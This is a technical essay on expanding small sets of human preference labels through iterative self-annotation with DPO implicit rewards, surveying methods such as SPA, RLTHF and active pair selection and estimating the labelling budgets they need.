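# Expanding a Small Set of Human Preference Labels by Iterative Self-Annotation, and Measuring Label Efficiency

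## What iterative self-annotation is

Iterative self-annotation is a method for training a language model on judgments of which of two answers is better, only a small share of which come from people. People label a first set of comparisons, called the seed. A model is trained on the seed and then labels many more comparisons. After training on these new labels, the resulting model labels the next batch. The seed may contain a couple of thousand comparisons, while models label tens of thousands.

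Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt asking for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. One answer opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The other opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", which breaks the rule, so the first answer is preferred. A few lines of code could assign that label, but without the rule in the prompt, somebody would have to read both poems and choose. Lambert also points out that the label is only relative. Both answers may be poor, but a model can still learn from which one is better.

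The cost of such a choice depends on who makes it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates 10 to 70 US cents a pair. It used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who could consult search engines and other language models. Some of the paper's authors also helped without pay, which probably lowers the estimate. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates 67 cents for a commercial service, based on Google Cloud's list price and a 304-word example. This excludes annotator training and any premium for experts. *HRLAIF* (2024) puts the cost at ¥6.3, a little under a dollar, with three annotators on every pair.

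At the rates of Liu and colleagues, labeling 60,000 pairs (about the size of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset) would cost $6,000 to $42,000 and take 20 to 30 weeks, since the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Buying from a vendor can cost far more than the price per label suggests. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, and warns that buyers have to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones because of quality problems.

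### From pairs to a training loss

To train on preference pairs, one needs a rule that connects an answer's score with the chance that a person prefers it. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The score, or reward, of answer $y$ is $r(x,y)$, with $r_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $r_2 = r(x,y_2)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference in scores, so equal scores give 50% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

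A reward model is a model that learns such scores from preference pairs. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, $\phi$ the reward model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over $D$. The loss falls as the score of $y_w$ rises above that of $y_l$. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to produce high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it close to a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before preference training.

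Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a language model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, and $\beta>0$ for the strength of the penalty. For any reward $r$, the model that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

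$Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho_r(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad\text{where}\quad \rho_r(x,y)=\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is expensive even to estimate, but it depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both answers, and it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$ turns the ratio into $\rho_\theta=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and yields the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

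$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The quantity inside, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y)$, is the implicit reward. It measures how much more probable an answer is after training than under the reference model. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, if training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other, their implicit rewards differ by 0.14, and Bradley-Terry gives the first answer only a 53% chance of being preferred. Log-ratios of +10 and −10 raise that chance to 88%, and they are easy to reach because an answer's log-probability adds up over all its words.

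The implicit reward can be used for self-annotation. Anyone who has trained a model with DPO on a small seed set can compute $\hat r_\theta$ for two unlabelled answers and mark the one with the higher reward as preferred.

### The loop

Published versions differ in details but follow the same steps in the same order. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies them to newly written answers. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies them to a fixed pool of pairs and trains a reward model instead of a chatbot.

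1. Train on the seed. Kim and colleagues start from 2,000 pairs with gold labels, a gold label being whatever an experiment treats as correct.
2. Generate or draw new data. In the first round Kim and colleagues take 8,000 new prompts and sample two answers to each from the current model; later rounds use 20,000 and 30,000 prompts. He and colleagues draw pairs whose answers already exist.
3. Label the new pairs. A model assigns each a pseudo-label, which the next training step treats as if it were correct. The labeller may be the model in training or a separate scorer.
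4. Filter. He and colleagues keep a pair only if the model gives its own label a probability of at least 0.8.
5. Train on what remains, with or without the seed mixed in.
6. Check the new model against gold labels held out of training, or have judges compare its answers with the previous model's.
7. Return to step 2 with the new model.

Steps 2 to 7 make up one round. People provide judgments at step 1 and should do so again at step 6, where their judgments are used to measure the model but not to train it. People may also have written the prompts in step 2, which takes some work, but much less than comparing answers. No person labels anything in steps 3 to 5. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, also require the process to run without ongoing human annotation, but allow a separate reward model or automatic judge. Liu and colleagues' pipeline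 only partly meets this requirement, because people keep labelling through all eight rounds of its first stage.

The choice in step 2 between generating and drawing determines whether the data are on-policy. Data are on-policy if the answers are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from any other source. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data also use "on-policy" loosely for answers from the same family of models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, classes repeated DPO as an on-policy method. Strictly, the data are on-policy only at the start of each round's training, because the answers stay fixed while the model changes.

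### How the loop can add anything

No new human judgments enter the training data after step 1, so pseudo-labels cannot add any information about people's preferences beyond what was already in the seed labels, the starting model and the prompts.

Suppose the model gives answer A a 70% chance of being preferred to B. Training it towards a label of "70% A" would change nothing, because the loss is already at its minimum. Kim and colleagues and He and colleagues both use hard labels instead, recording the pair as "A preferred", so training pushes the 70% upwards. With DPO, this makes answers like A more probable. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a 2026 analysis, studies a simplified version of the process in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, and each round shifts probability towards answers that were already more probable.

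Training a model on its own preference labels helps if the model ranks answers better than it writes them, which is often the case. Lambert observes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, for both people and models. Suppose a model trained on the seed labels picks the right answer in 70 of every 100 new pairs, and its mistakes have no pattern. Then 70 updates push the model in the right direction and 30 in the wrong one, and over many prompts the mistakes largely cancel. Kim and colleagues started with 2,000 seed pairs and added 58,000 over three rounds, spreading the seed's signal to prompts that no annotator saw.

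He and colleagues warn that a model trained on all its own pseudo-labels ends up performing just as it did at the start, an argument they take from older work on semi-supervised learning. It seems too strong for loops that write new answers. When Kim and colleagues switched off their treatment of doubtful labels, the model's length-controlled win rate still rose from 9.03% after the seed to 14.41%. (That is the share of comparisons a model wins before an automatic judge, here against GPT-4's answers, adjusted for answer length.)

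Answers sampled from the model being trained, called on-policy answers, may be another source of gain. A public seed often contains answers from other models, so some of its labels concern mistakes that the model in training would never make. On-policy pairs compare answers it actually writes. This reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and Lambert calls the need for on-policy data "not well documented". Kim and colleagues found that, in the second round, their loop pulled ahead of one that used a fixed external reward model. They conjecture that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the answers change. However, both loops trained on answers from the current model, so the comparison doesn't test the value of on-policy data, only the choice of labeller.

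The loop can also draw out preferences that the model acquired before anyone trained it on a seed. Kim and colleagues tested this by running the loop without a seed on a version of Mistral-7B already tuned to follow instructions, using the untuned base model as the reference. The win rate rose from 6.31% to 9.79%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 10.14% to 11.59%, so longer answers probably account for part of the gain. Human influence still entered through the instruction tuning, which created the difference between the tuned and base models that the implicit reward measures.

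None of these routes can correct an error that the seed labels and the model share. If the annotators favoured longer answers, which Lambert lists as a bias that passes from preference data into models, and the starting model has the same bias, the pseudo-labels will favour longer answers across many prompts. A confidence filter will keep those labels because the model assigns them high confidence, and later rounds can reinforce the bias.

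Errors that occur only in the seed labels or only in the model are less likely to persist than errors they share. Random errors in the seed labels aren't systematic, so training tends to average them out. Some such errors are to be expected. When Liu and colleagues had people relabel pairs without the help of language models, the new labels matched the project's gold labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Step 1 can reduce a model error that the seed labels contradict. But if the seed labels and the model share an error, nothing in steps 2 to 5 contradicts it. The gold labels used in the check can expose it, unless they come from annotators with the same bias.

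### Where the idea came from

Pseudo-labels began in classification. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained a neural network on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, treating the network's current most probable class for each unlabelled image as its true label. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this reduced the error from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labels and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000, so the method helped most when labels were scarcest. Lee explained the gain by the cluster assumption, which holds that examples of one class lie close together and sparse regions separate the classes. On this account, confident pseudo-labels push the boundary between classes into those sparse regions.

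There is less reason to expect such gaps in preference pairs. Liu and colleagues found many pairs in which both answers asked the user for clarification and differed only in phrasing.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to preferences about the behaviour of simulated robots. Its reward model compared short clips of a robot's behaviour. It pseudo-labelled clips from the robot's past experience and kept only labels with a confidence above 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. SURF also trained on cropped copies of the clips. On a difficult manipulation task, the robot reached a success rate of about 100% with a few hundred queries, against about 50% for the same method without pseudo-labels or cropping, so the gain is not due to pseudo-labels alone. A script answered the queries using the task's true reward, so the answers were free of a human annotator's slips and biases.

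Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) made the loop familiar for language models in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging answers, built from human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five, three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair. They used DPO to train a second model on 3,964 such pairs, then had that model produce 6,942 pairs in the same way to train a third. In head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4, the second model beat the first in 55.5% of cases, lost in 11.7% and tied in the rest. The third beat the second by a similar margin.

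Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve in the same way, so Yuan and colleagues infer that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They call the results preliminary because they ran only three iterations in a single setting. The model also became a better judge, and the gains from human data and from the loop can be measured separately. Adding the 1,630 judging examples to the seed raised the model's agreement with held-out human rankings from 65.1% of pairs to 78.7%. The two rounds of training on self-made labels then raised it to 81.7%.

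## Choosing which labels to buy from people

Iterative self-annotation uses human labels to train the model before the loop starts, to check it after each round, and to measure the finished model. Published label counts can leave out the last two uses. For example, Kim and colleagues count 2,000 labels, all of them seed labels for the initial training. A budget has to cover all three uses, with separate pairs for each.

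A model can memorise the pairs it trained on, so its agreement with people on those pairs is misleadingly high. The final test set also needs to be separate from the checking set, even though neither is used in training. Whoever runs the loop uses the checking set to decide which round's model to keep, and picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to pick one raised by chance. Suppose five rounds give equally good models, each agreeing with people on 70% of pairs. If their scores on 200 checking pairs varied independently, the highest score would on average be almost four percentage points too high. Models from neighbouring rounds share many of their mistakes, so the real error is smaller, but the chosen model's score will still tend to be too high. A test set that nobody opens until they have chosen a model avoids this.

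### How many pairs the checks need

Take a checking set of 200 pairs on which the model picks the annotator's choice 70% of the time. The standard error, which is the typical distance between this score and the one an unlimited set would give, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{200}}\approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. True agreement could plausibly lie anywhere between about 64% and 76%. If the next round's model scores 67%, it has got six fewer pairs right, and nobody can tell that fall from noise.

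Scoring both models on the same pairs helps, because only the pairs on which exactly one of them is right affect the difference. If $d$ is the share of such pairs and $n$ is the total number of pairs, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. If $d$ is 10% of 200 pairs, a three-point fall means that the new model was the only one right on 7 pairs and the only one wrong on 13. If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least that bad would still occur 13% of the time. An observed three-point fall is two standard errors from zero with about 440 pairs, or 885 if $d$ is 20%. Even with that many pairs, a real three-point fall would produce a result at least two standard errors below zero only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many pairs.

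Wrong labels in the checking set also make falls in accuracy look smaller. If a fifth of the checking labels are wrong at random, roughly the rate at which people and gold labels differed in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a real three-point fall is measured as 1.8 points, because every loss on a wrongly labelled pair looks like a gain. Taking the majority vote of three labels per pair would halve the error rate and raise the measured fall to 2.4 points. But spending the same money on single labels for three times as many pairs would measure the change more precisely.

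A budget of 3,000 labels, about $2,000 at 67 cents each, might be split into 2,000 for training, 450 for checking and 550 for the final test. On 550 pairs, a score of 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the main question is whether the self-annotation loop works at all, it would be reasonable to move more of the training labels into measurement.

Cheaper judgments can, within limits, stretch the budget for checking a model. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate a quantity when labels from two AI models are free, a person's choice of the better label costs one unit, and an exact label costs more. They prove that without a meaningful share of exact labels, the estimate stays wrong however much data there is. The cheaper choices are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. The paper is about estimation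 rather than model training, but checking a model is also an estimation problem. By the same logic, a strong model could judge thousands of extra checking pairs, but measuring and correcting its bias would still require gold labels.

### Random drawing and active selection

Checking and test pairs should be drawn at random from the prompts and answers of interest, because a score on deliberately difficult pairs doesn't apply to ordinary ones. Training pairs can be chosen more freely. In active selection, a model or a formula ranks the unlabelled pairs, and people label the ones that are expected to improve the trained model most.

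Bradley-Terry gives one way to rank pairs. If the model gives the first answer a probability $p$ of winning, and $p$ is about right, one label carries information $p(1-p)$ about the difference in scores. That is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so one label on a pair at 50% is as informative as about five on a pair at 95%. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports results that fit this from buying labels over several rounds. Pairs with a small margin, or difference in score, were generally better to label than random pairs or pairs with a large margin. The experiments also favour spending more of the budget in the early rounds, which makes sense for self-annotation because an early label influences every later pseudo-label. Kim and colleagues take this to the extreme by using all their training labels before the first round.

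A margin can be small because the model hasn't yet learned what people want, in which case the label teaches it something. It can also be small because the two answers are equally good, and then the annotator's choice is close to random. A rule based on margins alone can't distinguish these cases.

Favouring pairs with large margins, meaning large differences in estimated reward, is riskier. *ACTIVEDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier method, APLP, whose rule partly favours such pairs. With Llama-2-7B, APLP did well in the first round but badly later, and ended up worse than choosing pairs at random. Lin and colleagues explain that an untrained model's large margins are often wrong, so people's labels correct them, but later most of the large margins are right and the labels only confirm them.

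Their own method, ActiveDPO, ranks pairs by how a label would change the model. For each pair it computes the gradient of the implicit reward for each answer, which is the direction in parameter space that would raise that reward fastest, and takes the difference $g$ between the two. It then picks the pair with the highest

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g},\qquad V=\sum_{\text{pairs already chosen}} g\,g^\top$$

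The matrix $V$ records the gradient directions covered by the pairs whose labels have already been bought. Suppose nine of those pairs have gradients along one direction and one has a gradient along another, all with length 1. A new pair along the first direction scores 1/3 and a new pair along the second scores 1, so the method buys a label for the second. To keep the computation manageable, Lin and colleagues take gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale each gradient to length 1 so that answer length doesn't determine the choice.

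In each round of Lin and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and ActiveDPO chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labelling. They report higher rewards than with random selection on Reddit summaries and long-form question answering, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They show the gains only in plots, and in one of the six combinations of model and task the methods end with similar rewards. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the final answers. The experiment therefore shows how fast each method learns one reward model's preferences, without the inconsistency of human labels when two answers are close in quality.

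In another experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B, each on a different half of a dataset, and then trained both on each of three sets of preference pairs. The set that gave one copy its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. Labels chosen to suit today's model may therefore work poorly if reused to train its successor, a risk that labels on randomly chosen pairs don't carry.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose all the pairs before buying any labels. They also look at the directions in which labels would move the model, but weight each direction by how much it affects the model's output. Their rule spreads the labels over the candidate pairs so as to minimise

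$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\big)$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how well the chosen pairs cover each direction and $I$ how strongly the output depends on it. Under their assumptions, the gap between the trained model and the best possible one is proportional to this quantity divided by the number of labels, up to constants. For a simple case, take two directions, one with weight 4 and the other with weight 1, and pairs that each cover only one of them. Splitting the labels evenly gives 4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10. Putting two thirds on the heavier direction gives 6 + 3 = 9, so the same bound needs 10% fewer labels.

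Han and colleagues tested the rule on film reviews with GPT-2-large, buying 175 labels in each run. In one test they used it to choose 175 of 1,000 prompts, and in the other to choose one pair from eight answers to each of 175 prompts. The rule's choices gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model than taking the first 175 prompts or the first two answers. Since they drew new prompts and answers for each run, taking the first ones is close to choosing at random.

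Their other test used human labels from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two chatbot answers. This comparison is weaker because the baseline was again the first pairs in the pool, but the pool was a fixed file of 160,800 pairs. If the file is ordered by type of conversation, its first half is less varied than a random half would be. GPT-4.1 preferred the models trained on selected pairs, but at budgets of 80,400 and 96,480 labels, so the result has little bearing on a seed set of 2,000 labels.

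Selection can also work on the answers alone, with no estimate of preference. In Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, the model writes up to 128 answers to a prompt, and people would compare only two. The method, AEPO, looks for two answers that each resemble the rest of the batch but differ from each other. With $u(a,b)$ for the similarity of two answers and $\bar u(a)$ for an answer's average similarity to the others, it picks the pair with the highest

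$$\bar u(a)+\bar u(b)-\lambda\,u(a,b)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much difference counts. The 2024 version describes the first two terms as a measure of quality. The published version, Jinnai and Honda (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts*, speaks of representativeness instead, which is more accurate, because a typical answer from a poor model is still poor.

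On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a Mistral-7B model trained on pairs chosen with $\lambda=1$ beat its starting point in 60.3% of comparisons, against 57.1% to 57.9% when trained on randomly sampled answers. One reward model labelled the pairs and a different one judged the results. With a second judge, the gain over random sampling was about one point (57.0% against 55.5% to 56.2%). With $\lambda=0$, the method picks the two most typical answers, which are often near-copies of each other, and it did worse than random sampling with both judges.

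Jinnai and Honda also tested using a fixed budget to score more answers to fewer prompts. Scoring four answers to each of half the prompts, then training on the best and worst, did slightly better than training on random pairs. Scoring 128 answers to each of 1/64 of the prompts lowered the win rate to 52.9%. On HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, scoring eight answers per prompt worked well even with fewer prompts, so the right balance depends on the task. Still, scoring two answers to each of many prompts seems the safer way to start.

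I think the evidence supports using random pairs spread over many prompts for a first seed of a couple of thousand labels. The measured gains from selecting pairs are one to three points, and they come from experiments where reward models, not people, supplied the labels. Selection by margin also requires a model that can already partly predict people's preferences, so it is more useful for a second purchase of labels than for the first.

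### Letting a model label first and people correct it

A model can also label everything first, and people can then correct the labels most likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) does this in rounds on a random quarter of the dataset.

1. A general-purpose model, GPT-4o in the main runs, labels every pair from a written description of the task and of what makes an answer good.
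2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. For each pair, subtract the reward of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the reward of the one it chose, then sort the pairs by this difference. A large positive difference means that the reward model firmly agrees with the label. A negative difference means that it disagrees even after training on that label, often because the label conflicts with what most others taught it.
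4. Find the two places where the sorted curve bends sharply. Above the first, the "elbow", GPT-4o's labels are mostly right. Below the second, the "knee", they are much less reliable.
5. Compute the "reflection point" by reversing the sign of the difference at the elbow. If the elbow lies at +2, the reflection point lies at −2. Beyond it, the reward model opposes the labels as firmly as it supports the easy ones, so the procedure flips those labels without asking anyone. People start labelling at the reflection point and label 4% of the working quarter in each round.
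6. Build the next training set from people's labels, each repeated four times, and from GPT-4o's labels on the reliable side of the curve. A setting called the back-off ratio controls how far from the knee to stop. It starts at 60%, which leaves out many doubtful labels, and falls to 10% in later rounds.
7. Train a new reward model and return to step 3. After the last round, the reward model labels the full dataset, and a language model trains on the result with DPO.

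Xu and colleagues consider human labels inefficient in the middle of the curve, where GPT-4o is right slightly more than half the time. This is compatible with the small-margin rule because the human labels serve different purposes in the two cases. A person's choice always adds a label to a pair that has none. If GPT-4o has already labelled the pair, a person's choice changes the data only by overturning that label, which happens most often where GPT-4o is usually wrong.

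Xu and colleagues used HH-RLHF, with 161,000 training pairs, and TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries with 93,000. On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with labels on 6% of the dataset. On TL;DR it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. These percentages amount to about 9,700 and 6,500 labels, several times the seed that Kim and colleagues used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged language models trained on the resulting labels, comparing each with the same model before preference training:

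| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Full annotation | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, RLTHF's lead over full annotation is roughly two standard errors on each dataset. This estimate doesn't account for differences between training runs. Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to removing doubtful labels.

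Choosing which pairs people label probably contributes less than the comparison with random selection suggests. On HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues report that their method gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection, which implies that the randomly chosen labels added only about one point. But those labels were added without the repetition or the removal of doubtful GPT-4o labels. Xu and colleagues also ran their own method without either step, starting from GPT-4o mini's labels. Five rounds of targeted labeling then raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%. Targeting therefore does little by itself, and a fair test would apply the same repetition and cleaning when labels are chosen at random.

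Buying labels over several rounds seems to help. It beat buying them all at once by up to 4.2 points, but rounds of 4% were not clearly better than rounds of 8%. Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches, because each extra batch requires another training run and another wait for annotators.

The 6–7% figure also depends on what counted as a human label. The experiment used no new annotations. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label that contradicted its predictions (25% of labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). They used the altered labels as the ground truth, as the answers of RLTHF's simulated annotators and as the full-annotation baseline. This made the baseline harder to beat, since DPO on the original HH-RLHF labels won only 51.0% of comparisons. But it also made the simulated annotators unusually consistent, with choices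 a reward model could predict, and that consistency required the entire set of human labels. Someone who buys 6% of the labels from real annotators will get less consistent ones, and the experiment doesn't show how well RLTHF would work with those labels.

Validation required no human labels, because GPT-4o labelled the reward model's validation pairs. People also confirm a small sample of the easy pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. Xu and colleagues don't state whether the 6–7% includes the test labels, and they appear to have used test accuracy to settle on a quarter of the data and to decide which round to stop at. A buyer would need a labelled set for measuring accuracy to make those decisions.

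### Whether a seed is needed at all

RLTHF starts with a written description of good answers instead of the usual seed of human labels, and people add labels later. In the run mentioned earlier, Kim and colleagues used no preference labels at all, and the length-controlled win rate of an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B rose from 10.14% to 11.59%.

That is weak evidence of improvement. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so if each comparison counts as a plain win or loss, a score near 11% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A gain of 1.45 points from one run could be chance. With 2,000 seed labels and a different starting model, the loop added more than six points to the score from training on the seed alone. In a shorter run with only about 500 seed labels, it still beat training on the seed alone.

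The run still relied on supervision, because its implicit reward came from instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers that people or other models wrote. The loop could extend the preferences reflected in those examples to new prompts, but it could not learn a preference they didn't contain, such as a company's own rules for what a summary should leave out.

Xu and colleagues' runs without human labels are consistent with this. Starting from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of retraining raised accuracy from 75.0% to 75.7% on HH-RLHF and from 74.7% to 75.2% on TL;DR. If the starting model already has roughly the right preferences, a run without a seed may be worth trying, since training takes only computing time. Checking and testing still require human labels, because without them nobody can tell whether the starting model's preferences were right.

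## Labelling new pairs with the model being trained

After humans label the seed set, the model being trained can label the tens of thousands of pairs that follow. It can score an answer by its implicit reward, or it can be prompted to judge how good the answer is. SPA, the procedure developed by Kim and colleagues, is based on the implicit reward.

### The SPA procedure

SPA's initial model, $\pi_{\text{init}}$, is Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, instruction-tuned on a collection of chat conversations. Kim and colleagues train it with DPO for three passes over 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback to get the seed-trained model $\pi_0$. They keep only the prompts from the rest of UltraFeedback and split them into sets of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 for the three rounds.

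In round $t$, the latest model $\pi_{t-1}$ writes two answers to each prompt, each at most 300 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The procedure then computes the probability that the first answer is better:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

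The pseudo-label marks $y_1$ as preferred if $p$ is above 0.5, and $y_2$ otherwise. One pass of DPO over the new pairs turns $\pi_{t-1}$ into $\pi_t$. During this pass, Kim and colleagues soften the labels that look least reliable, which adds about a point to the final length-controlled win rate.

The procedure uses two reference models, which are easy to confuse when reimplementing it. Labelling always compares the latest model with $\pi_{\text{init}}$. DPO training compares the model being trained with $\pi_{t-1}$, the model from the start of the round, so the penalty limits how far the model moves within one round but not over the whole run.

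Kim and colleagues needed five to six hours on four A6000 graphics cards to generate and label responses to 10,000 prompts and train on them. At that rate, all 58,000 prompts would take 29 to 35 hours.

### One label worked by hand

Take $\beta=0.1$ and two answers with these log-probabilities:

| | Current model | Reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | −120 | −126 | +6 | 0.6 |
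| Answer 2 | −95 | −97 | +2 | 0.2 |

The rewards differ by 0.4, which gives answer 1 a probability of $\sigma(0.4)\approx 0.60$ of being preferred, so SPA marks it as preferred. Unless the softening step changes its label, this pair gets the same label as a pair with a probability of 0.99.

Yet the current model is about 70 billion times as likely to write answer 2, since a gap of 25 in log-probability is a factor of $e^{25}$. Such gaps are common because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and each token can only lower it. Long or unusually worded answers therefore get low values whatever their quality. If the log-probability alone were the reward, the difference would be $0.1\times(-25)=-2.5$, and answer 1 would have only an 8% chance of winning. Labels made this way would tend to favour short, predictable answers.

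Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes most of this effect. Answer 1 was improbable before preference training, but training made it about 400 times more probable ($e^6$) and Answer 2 about seven times more probable ($e^2$). The implicit reward compares these two changes. In the first round, the current model differs from the reference only by its training on the 2,000 seed labels, so the changes reflect what it learned from them.

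The value of $\beta$ doesn't change which answer wins, since it multiplies both rewards, but it does change the confidence. At $\beta=0.01$ the same pair would get 51% instead of 60%, so a confidence threshold that works at one value of $\beta$ won't work at another.

From the second round on, the choice of reference model also determines which training counts. The model that labels the second round's pairs is $\pi_1$, and its log-ratio splits into two parts:

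$$\log\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The first part comes from training on the seed labels, and the second from training on the pseudo-labels of round 1. Using $\pi_0$ as the reference removes the first part. Suppose the seed-trained model gave the two answers above log-probabilities of −121 and −98. Seed training therefore raised answer 1 by 5 and lowered answer 2 by 1, while round 1 raised answer 1 by 1 and answer 2 by 3. With the initial model as the reference, answer 1 wins as before. With $\pi_0$ as the reference, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.3, and answer 2 wins with a probability of 0.55.

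### Four labellers compared

Kim and colleagues tested these choices by running round 2 four times from the model produced by round 1, with different labellers and the softening step switched off. One labeller was PairRM, an external reward model trained on about 500,000 pairs.

| Labeller in round 2 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| (Model before round 2) | 10.57% | 11.89% |
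| Implicit reward, initial model as reference | 15.08% | 19.56% |
| Implicit reward, previous round's model as reference | 13.73% | 17.66% |
| PairRM | 13.57% | 13.72% |
| Current model's probability, no reference | 12.83% | 12.35% |

The ranking of the three self-labelling variants is consistent with the arithmetic. Removing the reference model lowers performance by 2.25 points. Using the previous round's model as the reference, instead of the initial model, lowers it by 1.35, plausibly because the labels then depend only on what the model learned from its own pseudo-labels. Kim and colleagues don't offer that explanation, but it follows from the split above. The theoretical guarantees in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* concern the variant that did worst here, which limits their practical relevance.

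The gaps are small for a benchmark of 805 prompts, on which a score near 14% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The four models answered the same prompts, so the differences between them are somewhat more precise, but the table gives only one score for each labeller. SPA's results can also vary with the seed set. With three different seed sets, Kim and colleagues got length-controlled win rates of 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38% after two rounds. The 0.16-point gap between PairRM and the implicit reward with the previous model as reference is therefore too small to be meaningful, and even the lead from using the initial model as reference could shrink in a repeat.

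Every labeller also improved the model, including the one without a reference. A run with random labels would have shown how much of the improvement came from the labels rather than from another round of training on the model's own answers.

Kim and colleagues attribute PairRM's lower score to distribution shift. They argue that the model's answers move away from those PairRM was trained on, and that the implicit reward changes with the answers while PairRM does not. They note that the two labellers performed about equally in the first round.

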